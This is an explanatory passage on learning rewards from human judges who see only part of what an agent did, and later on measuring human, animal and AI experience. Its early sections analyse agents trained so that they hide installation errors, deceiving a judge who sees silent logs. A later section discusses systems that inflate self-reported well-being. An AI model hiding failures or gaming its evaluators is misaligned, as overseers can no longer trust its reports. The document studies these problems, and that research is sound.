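The constant c is harmless, as it was in ordinary RLHF. G′ is a change in values that does not affect the judge's choices. The paper calls the set of all such changes, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity.

The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change in the returns that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge sees. With only the plain photos, raising the value of washing by 2 and lowering the value of wetting by 2 is in the kernel. With the dirty-water photos it isn't, because the change then averages to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.

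Γ is the calculation that adds up the rewards for single states to get the return of a whole run, giving later rewards less weight if developers discount the future. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that this calculation can produce. A change outside im Γ would require the same state to have different rewards in different runs, so the theorem rules it out. The symbol ∩ means that a change counts as ambiguity only if it belongs to both sets.

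The choice probabilities determine only the differences between the judge's ratings, as in the derivation of the observation return. Adding G′ to G leaves every rating unchanged, and adding c shifts them all by the same amount.

### How visible runs can settle hidden ones

If a given run always produces the same observation, and two different runs share an observation, there are fewer observations than runs. The ratings then give fewer equations than there are unknown returns, so ker B always contains nonzero changes to the returns. The developers can then only hope that the structure of the rewards rules out those changes.

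This works in the NumPy version of the installation example, where the judge can recognise every run except the two that leave a log mentioning only Python. Trying to install NumPy without Python fails visibly and is worth −1. Installing Python first and then failing visibly is worth 0, so installing Python must be worth 1. A judge who thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed rates the ambiguous log at 1.5. Since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5, developers who know the judge's 10% estimate can work out that having both packages is worth 6.

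Timing can also provide the missing information. In another of the paper's examples, an agent passes through one of two states that look identical, and it tends to stay longer in one of them. A judge who knows this will form different beliefs after a short stay than after a long one. The ratings of short and long stays then determine the value of each state, much as the two kinds of photo do for the floor.

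A dangerous ambiguity remains in the CUDA version, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent added the instruction that discards error messages. The judge's ratings therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward model could assign a very high value to success with the instruction and a very low one to success without it, and still predict every choice correctly. An agent trained on those rewards would discard error messages, even though nothing in the judge's values favours this.

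### A test with a simulated judge

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four settings where ordinary training had failed. They gave the training system the judge's exact beliefs, and they gave it the exact probability of each human choice instead of samples of those choices.

| Setting | Ordinary training | With the judge's beliefs | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, judge 50% sure that a silent log hides a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
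| CUDA, 10% chance of success, judge 90% sure | Log errors | Stop after the driver | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, judge 90% sure that a silent log means it is installed | Skip NumPy | Install with default log | Install with default log |
| NumPy, judge 10% sure | Install with verbose log | Install with default log | Install with default log |

The correction produced the best plan in three of the four settings. Both NumPy results follow from the theorem, since no ambiguity remains in those settings. The failure in the first CUDA setting also fits the theory, which allows rewards that favour hiding. The theory allows harmful rewards in the other CUDA setting as well, and the paper attributes the success there to luck.

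The margins between plans may explain some of this luck. In the setting that failed, logging errors is worth only 0.5 more than hiding them. If the judge thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely, their fitted values must average 11, and hiding is rated higher once the value of an open success falls below 10.5 and that of a success with errors hidden rises above 11.5. In the lucky setting, stopping is worth 3.5 more than the next best plan and an installation succeeds only one time in ten, so an error in dividing value between the two kinds of success would change the result only if it raised the value of an open success from 11 to more than 46.

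Even where the correction works, the judge may dislike the outcome. In the lucky setting, the suspicious judge's rating of the agent that correctly stops is 5.4 points too low. A developer who asked the same judge to compare the two trained agents would conclude that the correction had made the agent worse.

These environments have only a handful of states, and the judge is a formula. The experiment shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold exactly, but it provides little evidence about how well anyone could model a real person's beliefs.

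### When the belief model is slightly wrong

Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that the correct beliefs leave no ambiguity. If ρ measures the error in the assumed beliefs and is small enough, then

‖Ĝ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

The double bars measure the overall size of a set of numbers. Q depends on the judge's beliefs and becomes very large when the judge holds nearly the same belief after different observations. The same bound limits the error in the estimated value of any policy.

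In the floor example, suppose developers assume that dirty water makes the judge 88% sure of washing, when the true figure is 90%. They will infer values of about 4.1 and −0.1 instead of 4 and 0, which hardly matters. For the same mistake, the theorem's bound on the error is nearly 100, on a value of 4. The theorem shows that the inferred values approach the true ones as the errors in the belief model shrink towards zero, but developers could not use its bound to decide whether a particular belief model is good enough.

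The same example shows the danger of weak evidence. Suppose dirty water only raises the judge's confidence in washing from 50% to 55%, so that they rate those photos at 2.2. Developers who assume the confidence rose only to 51% will infer that washing is worth 12 and wetting −8. If they assume it fell to 45%, they will infer that washing is worth nothing and wetting is worth 4, which reverses the judge's values. A model of human beliefs could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, so the correction is safest when judges see some evidence that changes their minds substantially.

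### Beliefs about features

Real judges don't form beliefs about whole histories, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, works with something closer to the way people think. It assumes that a judge cares about a limited set of features, such as whether a program works or whether it has a security hole. The true return of a run is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the judge likes it:

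G(s) = Σ λ(s, f) × R(f), summed over all features f

Here λ(s, f) is how strongly feature f is really present in run s, and R(f) is how much the judge likes that feature. The judge has only an impression ε(o, f) of how strongly the feature is present, and rates the observation accordingly:

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, f) × R(f)

Developers fit R to the ratings using ε, then use λ to score what really happened. The same method also handles mistakes by judges who see everything but lack the skill to understand it, such as a judge who can see every line of an incorrect mathematical proof and still believes it is correct.

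Suppose a judge rates a program at 3 when they think it works and is safe, and at −4 when it works but has an obvious security hole. A working program is then worth 3, and a security hole lowers the score by 7. If another working program has a hole so subtle that the judge misses it, the judge will rate it at 3. The corrected score is −4, because the penalty learned from obvious holes also applies to subtle ones.

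If the judge had never noticed a security hole, their ratings would contain no information about how bad one is. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such gap remains. Their Theorem 2.11 shows that a model is complete if developers can build the features of every possible run by adding and subtracting multiples of the judge's impressions. Those impressions must vary enough to separate the effects of different features, but the judge need not have seen every combination.

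This gives developers a practical reason to choose carefully what they show judges. They could add simulated cases, or cases that judges can assess correctly, so that each important feature appears plainly at least sometimes. But someone or something must still detect the subtle hole before the corrected score can penalise it.

### A substitute for the judge's own features

Developers don't have a list of the features that a judge cares about, and the judge probably couldn't write one. Lang and Forré therefore propose that a different model could replace the true one if it *covers* the true model, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and judge's ratings that the true model allows.

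A model that covers the judge's beliefs and is complete leads to the true returns, according to Theorem 3.2. Because it covers the true model, at least one setting of its weights reproduces the judge's ratings and true returns. Because it is complete, all settings that reproduce the ratings give the same returns. Any setting that reproduces the ratings must therefore give the true returns, even if its features have no obvious meaning to a person.

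The two requirements are in tension. Adding features makes it more likely that the model can express whatever the judge cares about, but it also adds unknown weights, so the judge's impressions must be more varied to determine them all. Developers can reduce the number of unknowns by using what they already know about the judge. If the judge doesn't care whether an event happens on the left or the right, for example, developers can require mirror-image runs to have equal returns.

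Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. Such a network already represents many features of the text or images it processes, and researchers have found features that people can recognise by using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts. This connects to the theory because a sparse autoencoder converts the network's activity into those features by a linear map, and Lang and Forré show that a suitable linear map from the substitute's features to the judge's is what covering requires.

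The proposal depends on three conditions that may not hold. The network must represent everything the judge cares about in a form that such a map can extract. Developers must also adapt the network to reproduce the judge's impressions, including the mistakes. If it detects the subtle security hole and represents it as something the judge noticed, it will wrongly count the judge's rating of 3 as approval of the hole. Finally, the judge's impressions must be varied enough for a model with thousands of features to be complete.

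Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and describes the proposal as preliminary. It contains no experiment with a foundation model or a human judge, so it doesn't show whether these conditions hold well enough to improve training.

### Finding out what judges believe

Developers cannot generally infer both a judge's beliefs and values from the same choices. If a judge places no value on wetting, a rating of 3.6 for the dirty-water photo could mean that the judge is 90% sure washing took place and values it at 4, or is 50% sure and values it at 7.2. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Mindermann and Armstrong that learning both how a person chooses and what they value requires further assumptions.

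Developers could get the extra information by asking a sample of judges, before they rate a log, what they think happened and how sure they are. They could then train a model to predict the answers for other logs. Lang and colleagues suggest learning a model of B instead of specifying it by hand, though they don't test this. The answers would be most useful for simple facts that judges have considered, because a question about something they never thought of may create a belief that played no part in the rating.

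Alternatively, developers could assume that judges reason correctly from some starting assumptions, and calculate what they should believe. In a related setting, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) learns a model of how the environment changes, uses it to calculate beliefs along each recorded run, and bases the comparisons on those beliefs. This can distinguish histories that end in the same observation. But the calculated beliefs are those of someone who reasons with the learned model, and a person who misreads silent logs will believe something else.

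*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed in a human study that people's preferences also depend on how capable they think the agent is. A judge may prefer the start of a difficult route because they expect the agent to complete it perfectly. If the trained agent cannot do so, that preference can lead to a worse policy. A model of the judge's beliefs that covers only unseen events would miss this effect.

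Differences between judges create another difficulty, but they can also help developers infer values. Suppose two judges with the same values look at the plain photo of a shiny floor. One thinks washing and wetting are equally likely and rates it at 2. The other used to work as a cleaner, is 90% sure that the robot washed the floor, and rates it at 3.6. Developers who know each judge's belief can infer that washing is worth 4 and wetting 0, as they could from two kinds of photo. If they pool the judges, they have only an average belief of 70% and an average rating of 2.8, and many other pairs of values would fit those averages. Even when developers keep the judges separate, they have to assume that both share the same values, because otherwise the gap between the ratings could reflect different values rather than different beliefs.

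Existing data rarely allow this kind of analysis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that a typical dataset contains the prompt, the responses and the judge's choice, often with a timestamp. Datasets don't always include reliable identifiers for the judges, and they usually lack direct measures of a judge's state or of what the judge had seen before. Developers who want to fit each judge's beliefs separately would probably have to collect new data.

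### When the correction does harm

Training on appearances sometimes works, and correcting for beliefs can then make the result worse. Suppose a robot can clean a floor with either of two products or call a professional. Each product is worth 1 and the professional is worth 2. The judge always recognises the professional's work, but the two products leave the floor looking the same, and the judge thinks them equally likely. The judge's ratings are all correct, so training on them without correction selects the professional.

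A system that corrects for the judge's beliefs can infer only that the two products are worth 1 on average. It may assign 5 to one and −3 to the other, which fits every choice the judge makes, and the robot will then use the first product. Lang and colleagues give a case with this structure, and another in which the system can rate the worst available action as the best.

Developers could avoid this by assuming that options are equally good unless the judge's choices show otherwise. That assumption gives the right answer for the cleaning products, and it would have led the CUDA agent to log its errors in the setting where the correction failed. But when applied to a silent log, it would give stopping and hiding a failure the same value, which is the mistake that ordinary RLHF makes.

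Under a more cautious rule, the robot would consider all the values that fit the judge's choices and select the action whose lowest possible value is highest. Since either product could be very bad, the robot would call the professional. It would do the same even if one product really were worth 5, so a cautious robot passes up a good action whenever that action looks the same as a bad one. Lang and colleagues leave the choice of a safe rule to future work.

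Sometimes it is simpler to inspect a product directly. If an inspector tries one product and finds that it is worth 1, the other must also be worth 1, because the judge's ratings have already fixed the average. Adding a few such trusted labels to many cheap ratings from photographs can therefore remove an ambiguity that further ratings alone could never remove. In larger environments, developers need at least one trusted label for every independent way the values could change without affecting the judge's choices.

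## Collecting judgements about human experience

Developers can't inspect a person's feelings the way they can inspect a floor to see whether a robot cleaned it or only wetted it. The closest substitute is a self-report, which is a person's own statement about their experience. What a self-report measures depends on when the developer asks for it and how they word the question. Many developers instead ask someone other than the person who had the experience.

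### Whom to ask

Patients are the obvious people to ask about their own pain, because they have evidence that nobody else has. But they may be asleep, too young to talk or unwilling to complain. Onlookers, such as nurses or paid annotators, can judge thousands of cases, including imaginary ones. They see only outward signs, though, and infer the rest from their idea of how people usually feel.

Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that inferring values from people's choices, instead of asking them, ignores their inner experience, because wanting something and liking it depend on distinct processes in the brain. An intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Someone who can't stop scrolling through a news feed may badly want the next post and enjoy none of them. A system trained on their clicks would learn only what they want. Sotala tentatively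 suggests that liking matters more for value learning, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. A developer who agrees needs some evidence of how people feel as well as a record of what they do.

### When to ask

In experience sampling, a phone asks people at random times how they feel at that moment, so a person's average answer estimates how they feel over the whole waking day. *Learning Longitudinal Stress Dynamics from Irregular Self-Reports via Time Embeddings* (2025) describes studies that combine these prompts with phone and watch recordings of location, phone use and bodily signals. Researchers then train models to predict the stress that people report. Experience sampling relies very little on memory, but it interrupts people. Those who are driving or arguing tend to ignore the phone, so these moments rarely appear in the data.

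In the day reconstruction method, participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or having lunch, and say how long each lasted and how they felt during it. They rate twelve feelings, four positive and eight negative, from 0 ("not at all") to 6, according to a description of the questionnaire by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) reports that answers from 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This supports using the method to find patterns across a group more than to measure one person's day.

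Recording how long each episode lasts matters because pleasant episodes are often short. Suppose someone rates their happiness at 2 during nine hours of work, 1 during two hours of commuting and 6 during a one-hour dinner with friends. The three ratings average 3, but weighted by time they average about 2.2. According to the University of Michigan's release on the study, *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004), participants spent 11.5 hours of their waking day on the activities they enjoyed least, which were work, housework and commuting.

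Life-satisfaction questions instead ask people to judge their lives as a whole. The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, has people rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Their answers can depend on ambitions, comparisons with neighbours and beliefs about the future. An exhausted parent may have few pleasant hours and still answer 9. Someone whose partner is secretly unfaithful may also answer 9, but may give a lower rating after finding out.

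### How memory changes the answer

When people look back on an episode, their judgements often violate what Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity. This is the principle that adding moments of misery to an episode should make it worse overall, and adding moments of pleasure should make it better.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. The warmer water was still unpleasant, but less so for most students. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and then asked each student which one he would repeat. Twenty-two of the 32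 chose the long one.

Most students knew the long trial had lasted longer, but they said it had caused less discomfort overall. This can't be right, since the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. Kahneman and colleagues consider the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had finished the first 60 seconds would turn down a dry towel to keep a hand in slowly warming water.

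They explain the result by the peak–end rule, under which people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. For example, a patient might report pain every five minutes during two medical procedures, giving 2, 5, 8 in the first and 2, 5, 8, 5, 2 in the second. The second procedure contains all of the first and then ten more minutes of pain.

| Way of scoring the pain | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 5, 2 | Worse procedure |
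|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 22 | The second |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 5 | The first |
| Average of all reports | 5 | 4.4 | The first |

The plain average also favours the longer procedure, so the reversal doesn't depend on the peak–end rule being exactly right. It requires only that people pay little attention to duration, and the evidence for this is strong. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found that peak and end together correlated with later evaluations at 0.58. The overall average correlated about as strongly, while duration had almost no effect.

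Other studies differ on how well the peak, the end and the average of an experience predict how people remember it. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, the worst moment of an exercise test explained 43% of the variation in how breathless people remembered being, and the last moment added nothing. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how people remembered a demanding mental task. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a paper from November 2026, reviews evidence that the influence of peaks and ends weakens after three to seven weeks, when people rely more on their general knowledge of such events. It also cites a study in which people judged whole days mostly by the time-weighted average and largely ignored how the day ended.

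Onlookers' judgements have the same problem. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, judged an episode rated 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than one rated 2, 5, 8. In a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, the doctors and nurses who were present also judged each patient's discomfort by its worst and final moments, regardless of how long it lasted.

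A developer might try to correct remembered ratings by modelling how memory changes an experience and working backwards, as Lang and colleagues do to correct for a judge's beliefs. But if duration barely affects the ratings, they contain almost no information about how much worse it is to suffer for longer. The developer can measure duration separately, but has to learn how much it matters from reports made during the experience, or assume it.

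### Ratings, comparisons and trade-offs

Developers can ask people to rate an experience on a scale, say which of two experiences was better, or say how much of one experience they would accept to avoid another.

Comparisons are the easiest questions to answer consistently. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang et al., 2022) collected judgements of short videos and found that annotators agreed much more often about which of two videos was more pleasant than about which emotions a video made them feel. But comparisons can't show whether either option is good, and they are a poor guide to how much better one is than the other. For example, almost everyone would rather lose £100 than £101. The Bradley–Terry model infers a large gap in value from near-unanimous choices, so it would greatly overestimate this tiny difference.

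Questions about trade-offs can measure how much worse people judge one experience to be than another. Someone who would accept up to ten minutes of mild pain to avoid one minute of severe pain is treating the severe pain as ten times as bad. But to answer, they have to remember or imagine both pains and give proper weight to duration, which people do badly.

The main difficulty with ratings is that people may use the same scale differently. One person rates their happiness 7 on an ordinary good day, while another keeps the top of the scale for ecstasy and answers 7 only when delighted. Developers who pool the ratings treat these two answers as the same amount of happiness.

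The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose everyone in one town says they are "pretty happy", while in another town half say "not too happy" and half say "very happy". If the three answers score 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. If they score 1, 2 and 5, the second town is happier, by 3 to 2. If they score 1, 4 and 5, the first town is happier, by 4 to 3. We can't work out which scores are right from the survey, because it establishes only the order of the answers. People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are, which makes averages even harder to compare. Bond and Lang showed that changing the assumed scale could reverse several well-known findings about happiness. Economists who defend happiness research reply that many such reversals require people to use the scale in an implausibly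 uneven way.

Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed a practical correction in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). They asked people to rate things that should get the same answer from everyone, such as the life of a person in a short description, and used the differences to estimate how each person uses the scale. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their own lives at 7. Ana rates two described lives at 5 and 9, while Ben rates the same two at 5 and 7. Ana's rating puts her life halfway between the two, and Ben's rating puts his life level with the better one, so Ben is probably more satisfied. Benjamin and colleagues found large differences in scale use, some linked to age and other personal characteristics, and correcting for these differences changed some standard results.

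The correction assumes that Ana and Ben understand the descriptions alike and rate their own lives by the same standards as other people's. It also can't detect a difference in the feelings themselves. If everything hurts Ben twice as much as it hurts Ana, including the pain he imagines when he reads about someone else's, they could give identical answers.

### Whether people know how they feel

Everything so far assumes that people can tell how they feel while they are feeling it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes this in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), arguing that people are often wrong about their current experience even when they attend to it carefully. For example, most people believe they see a wide scene clearly, but if they look straight ahead while slowly bringing a playing card in from the side, they can't tell which card it is until it is almost in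 front of them. In another of his examples, Schwitzgebel sincerely denies being angry about having to do the dishes again, but his wife can tell from his face that he is.

If Schwitzgebel is right, an onlooker sometimes has better evidence than the person concerned, and even a report made at the time can't be treated as ground truth. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who wrote a book with him about their disagreement, replies that people go wrong mostly when they generalise about their experience. In Hurlburt's method, a beeper sounds at random, people note what was in their mind just before it, and a careful interviewer later helps them separate what they experienced from what they assume about themselves. Other philosophers reply that Schwitzgebel concentrates on hard cases and that hardly anyone is mistaken about being in severe pain. Schwitzgebel accepts that people do better with cases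 like severe pain but denies that these are typical.

The cold-water experiment gives some evidence that reports of pain are reliable. The students rated their discomfort from moment to moment on a dial from 0 to 14, and the average rating fell by 2.65 when the water warmed by one degree. Eleven of the 32 reported little or no relief, and nobody can check whether they felt none or failed to notice it. But the students' later choices fit their reports. Those eleven split almost evenly between the two trials, while 17 of the other 21 chose the long one.

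A developer can put a fair amount of trust in a person's simple report of strong pain while they feel it, and less in a report of mild or mixed feelings, such as whether they are slightly bored or slightly sad. Even people who are confused about what they feel learned words like "angry" while having feelings, which may not be true of an AI system that reports on itself.

### How reports became training data

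In 2020, researchers began to turn judgements of this kind into large datasets for training models. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 written examples that test a model's knowledge of common moral judgements. For one part of it, annotators wrote pairs of short scenarios and said which one a typical person in the United States would consider more pleasant for the person in it. Other annotators then ranked the same scenarios, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement. In one of the remaining pairs, someone bites into a sweet-looking apple that turns out to be sour in one scenario, and into a capsule of laundry detergent in the other.

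The models learned a score for each scenario from these rankings, using the same calculation that fits a reward model in RLHF. The best model ranked most pairs correctly, but this doesn't guarantee sensible scores. Another model in the study scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at 11.5, so a system that maximised its scores would turn down the extra $1,000. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth above being in a severe car accident. The model had learned which of two similar events people prefer, and this didn't give it a sensible scale for sums of money or numbers of deaths.

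Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues moved from text to video, partly because recommendation systems built to increase watch time can favour videos that make people envious or angry. For the Video Cognitive Empathy dataset, they removed the sound from 61,046 clips, each about 14 seconds long, and showed each clip to about 13 annotators. The annotators chose from 27 emotions, including awkwardness and nostalgia, and rated the strength of each chosen emotion from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the full range of responses to each clip because viewers often reacted differently.

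Video to Valence contains rankings of 26,670 of these clips by valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels. Nine annotators judged each pair of clips, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Best model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, pleasantness (about 23,000 pairs) | Which scenario is more pleasant for the person in it | 81.9% of pairs, or 67.4% on a harder test | 50% |
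| Video Cognitive Empathy | Which emotions the video made them feel | 68.9% (the model's first choice was among the viewers' top three emotions) | 11.1% |
| Video to Valence | Which video other annotators would find more pleasant | 86.7% of pairs, or 44.6% of complete rankings of three or four videos | 50%, or 17% |

The two video datasets share many clips but contain different kinds of judgements. For Video Cognitive Empathy, annotators reported how a clip made them feel. For Video to Valence, they had to guess which clip other annotators would find more pleasant, and the instructions suggested going by their own feelings only when uncertain. The two kinds of judgement agreed well on these clips. A simple formula that used viewers' reports of all 27 emotions predicted 89.6% of the pleasantness rankings, although reports of joy alone predicted only 51%.

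Much of that agreement may come from leaving out the hard cases. The filter for Video to Valence removed every pair on which two or more annotators disagreed with the rest, and disagreement is most likely where people's feelings differ or are hard to read. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly assumed that each scenario contained everything needed to judge it, which excludes hidden states. Most annotators for the video datasets were from the United States, and Mazeika and colleagues advise against using the data in real products.

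The video datasets also record the viewer's feelings, not those of the people in the videos. Someone who watches a stranger fall off a skateboard may be amused even if the stranger has broken a wrist. A model could predict the viewer's amusement perfectly without learning anything about the stranger's injury.

### Tests on people's own answers

More recent studies test whether models can predict what particular people say about their own lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The models were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression fitted to the survey data. The difference of as much as 0.43 points is about the effect of a major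 event such as losing a job.

The models' predictions were least accurate for the people who were least satisfied. Most of the models gave too much weight to education, which people often write about as a route to a good life, and all of them gave too little weight to how free people felt. They also underestimated the differences between countries. To investigate why, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models invented research findings, for example that hearing unicorn voices improves life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion reduces it. Three of the four models then made intermediate predictions for descriptions that mixed the wording of the two findings, which suggests that they relied on similarity of wording.

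These were small models even in 2025. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 93,901 people in 66 countries. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes would be more satisfied on average. But among people in the same income group, the models' predictions varied 24 to 60% less than the people's own answers.

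Some of this compression is unavoidable when a model makes a single best guess. If half the people with a certain profile answer 4 and half answer 8, guessing 6 for all of them minimises the squared error but removes the variation. Regression models trained on the survey had the same fault. The language models did correctly predict more variation among poorer people, and in Claude's case this pattern remained almost unchanged when Powdthavee removed income from the profiles. Their predictions may therefore help researchers decide which groups to survey, but they are a poor substitute for the survey because they miss many of the most miserable people.

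Overall accuracy can hide the same weakness. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy but a macro F1 score of 73%. Macro F1 gives every answer category equal weight, however few people are in it, so the gap means the model did much worse on the rarer answers.

### Felt, reported and expected experience

A system trained on any of these data may learn to target how people feel, what they say they feel, or what an onlooker would expect them to feel. These three targets agree in easy cases but differ when the system is optimized to raise its score.

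Maximising what onlookers expect produces lives that look pleasant to a typical observer. A care home run this way would hold a lot of parties. Residents who hate parties would lose out, and so would those whose pain doesn't show, because onlookers wouldn't lower the score for either group.

People's reports of how they feel are harder to raise through appearances alone, but a system can still raise them without making anyone feel better. It can ask just after a compliment, avoid asking people who are likely to complain, or persuade everyone that a 9 is a normal answer. It can also change how people remember an experience. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors held the tip of the instrument still for a short time before removing it, which added a period of milder discomfort at the end. These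 patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were slightly more likely to return for another (odds ratio 1.41, with about half of all patients returning).

A system rewarded for patients' ratings would learn the same trick. The trick isn't clearly wrong, since a patient who returns may have a cancer caught early. But Armitage (2025) argues in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* that patients would want to know that a doctor was prolonging their pain for this purpose, and that doing so without telling them takes away their choice. It is also unknown whether the trick would still work if patients were told about it. In health economics, *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* suggests that ratings of the peak and end could estimate experience accurately and might be used in the calculations by which health services compare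 treatments, but warns that they leave out much of what happened. For the two procedures in the table, such ratings would favour the one with more pain.

People want more than pleasant feelings, so felt experience would be an incomplete target even if a developer could measure it perfectly and avoid all these problems. Someone who wants a faithful partner doesn't just want to feel as if they had one. Mazeika and colleagues worry about a future of mindless, stimulating technology and suggest rewarding AI systems for the variety of emotions that people feel as well as their pleasantness. But a system could meet that goal by showing people a well-chosen series of films. In the hospital, maximising comfort alone would mean sedating every patient who could safely be sedated, including those who would put up with some pain to stay awake and talk to their families.

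## Judging the experience of animals and AI systems

A nurse who suspects that a calm-looking patient is in pain can ask where it hurts. The answer may be wrong, but the nurse and the patient have similar bodies and learned the word "pain" in similar ways, so the nurse has a fair idea of how far to trust the answer. A cat can't answer the question, and although a chatbot can answer at length, nobody yet knows how far to trust what it says.

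Judges have to infer the experience of an animal or an AI system from indicators, such as a facial expression, a choice or a pattern of activity inside a neural network, using a theory of what those indicators mean. Nobody can check the theory against the experience itself. The theory is well supported for cats, because they share much of our evolutionary history, have similar nerves and respond to the drugs that relieve human pain, but it has no such support for AI systems.

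### Pain in an animal's face

A grimace scale replaces a judge's general impression with a few specific observations. To build one for cats, Evangelista and colleagues filmed 35 pet cats in pain and 20 control cats (*Facial expressions of pain in cats*, 2019). They picked out five features: the ears, the tightness around the eyes, the tension in the muzzle, the whiskers and the position of the head. A trained rater scores each feature from 0 (no sign of pain) to 2 (a clear sign), and the cat's score is the total divided by the maximum of 10. A cat with tightly narrowed eyes (2), slightly flattened ears (1) and a slightly tense muzzle (1) scores 0.4, just above the study's recommended threshold of 0.39 for giving painkillers.

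Four raters independently scored 110 images. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.89. This shows that the raters saw much the same thing in the faces, but not that it was pain. To establish that the scores reflected pain, the researchers checked that cats in pain scored higher than control cats, that the scores correlated with an older pain scale used by vets (0.86), and that the scores fell after the cats received painkillers.

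The painkiller test is the most informative, because the older scale also depends on human interpretation and could contain the same mistakes. But a drug can also change an animal's facial expression without changing what the animal feels. Miller and colleagues (2015) found that anaesthetic gas alone could raise grimace scores in mice.

Researchers have since trained models to do the scoring. Steagall and colleagues (2023) used 3,447 photographs of cats' faces to build a system that could run on a smartphone. One network locates 37 points on the face, and a second model predicts the grimace score from their geometry. The best version predicted human raters' scores with 95.5% accuracy, but a system trained to match those scores also learns the raters' errors. The shape of a cat's face can cause such errors. Finka and colleagues (2020) found that the relaxed faces of Scottish Fold cats showed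 more pain-like features than the faces of ordinary cats in pain. A developer can correct for breed only because vets have other evidence that a relaxed Scottish Fold isn't suffering.

### Asking experts how bad it is

A grimace score can show that an animal is in pain now, but it gives little idea of how much pain an injury causes over a lifetime. Researchers estimate this through expert elicitation, in which specialists turn scattered evidence into numbers. In *Quantifying Pain in Laying Hens* (2021), Cynthia Schuck-Paulim and Wladimir Alonso define four intensities of pain by how much each disrupts an animal's life. An animal can ignore "annoying" pain most of the time, "disabling" pain prevents most other activity, and "hurtful" pain falls between the two. "Excruciating" pain is unbearable even for a few seconds.

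For each stage of an injury, researchers using the method estimate how likely each intensity of pain is, given what is known about the animal's behaviour, physiology and response to drugs. If a stage lasts 100 hours and the chance of disabling pain is 20%, that stage adds 20 expected hours of disabling pain to the total. Schuck-Paulim and Alonso estimate that keeping a hen in an aviary instead of a conventional cage spares her at least 275 hours of disabling pain.

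The main dispute is over comparisons between species. Pain that stops a hen from eating counts as disabling, but it may not feel as bad as pain that stops a person from eating. Some researchers expect simpler brains to produce weaker feelings, but the biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that a less intelligent animal might need stronger pain to learn the same lesson. In 2023, Bob Fischer used several theories and a long list of traits to estimate, for the research group Rethink Priorities, how intense an animal's experiences can get relative to a human's. For chickens, the middle estimate is 0.33 of the human range, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.87. Much of this spread comes from disagreement between theories, so observing chickens further would reduce only part of it.

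### What AI systems say about themselves

Language models are difficult to judge because they can produce any report at all. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) explains why their current reports are weak evidence of experience. The text that models learn from contains many statements by people that they are in pain, as well as science fiction about conscious machines and claims that AI is never conscious. A model can reproduce any of these without drawing on information about its own internal states. Human raters then push its answers further in one direction. A company may reward its assistant for denying that it has feelings, while users of a romantic chatbot may reward it for claiming to have them.

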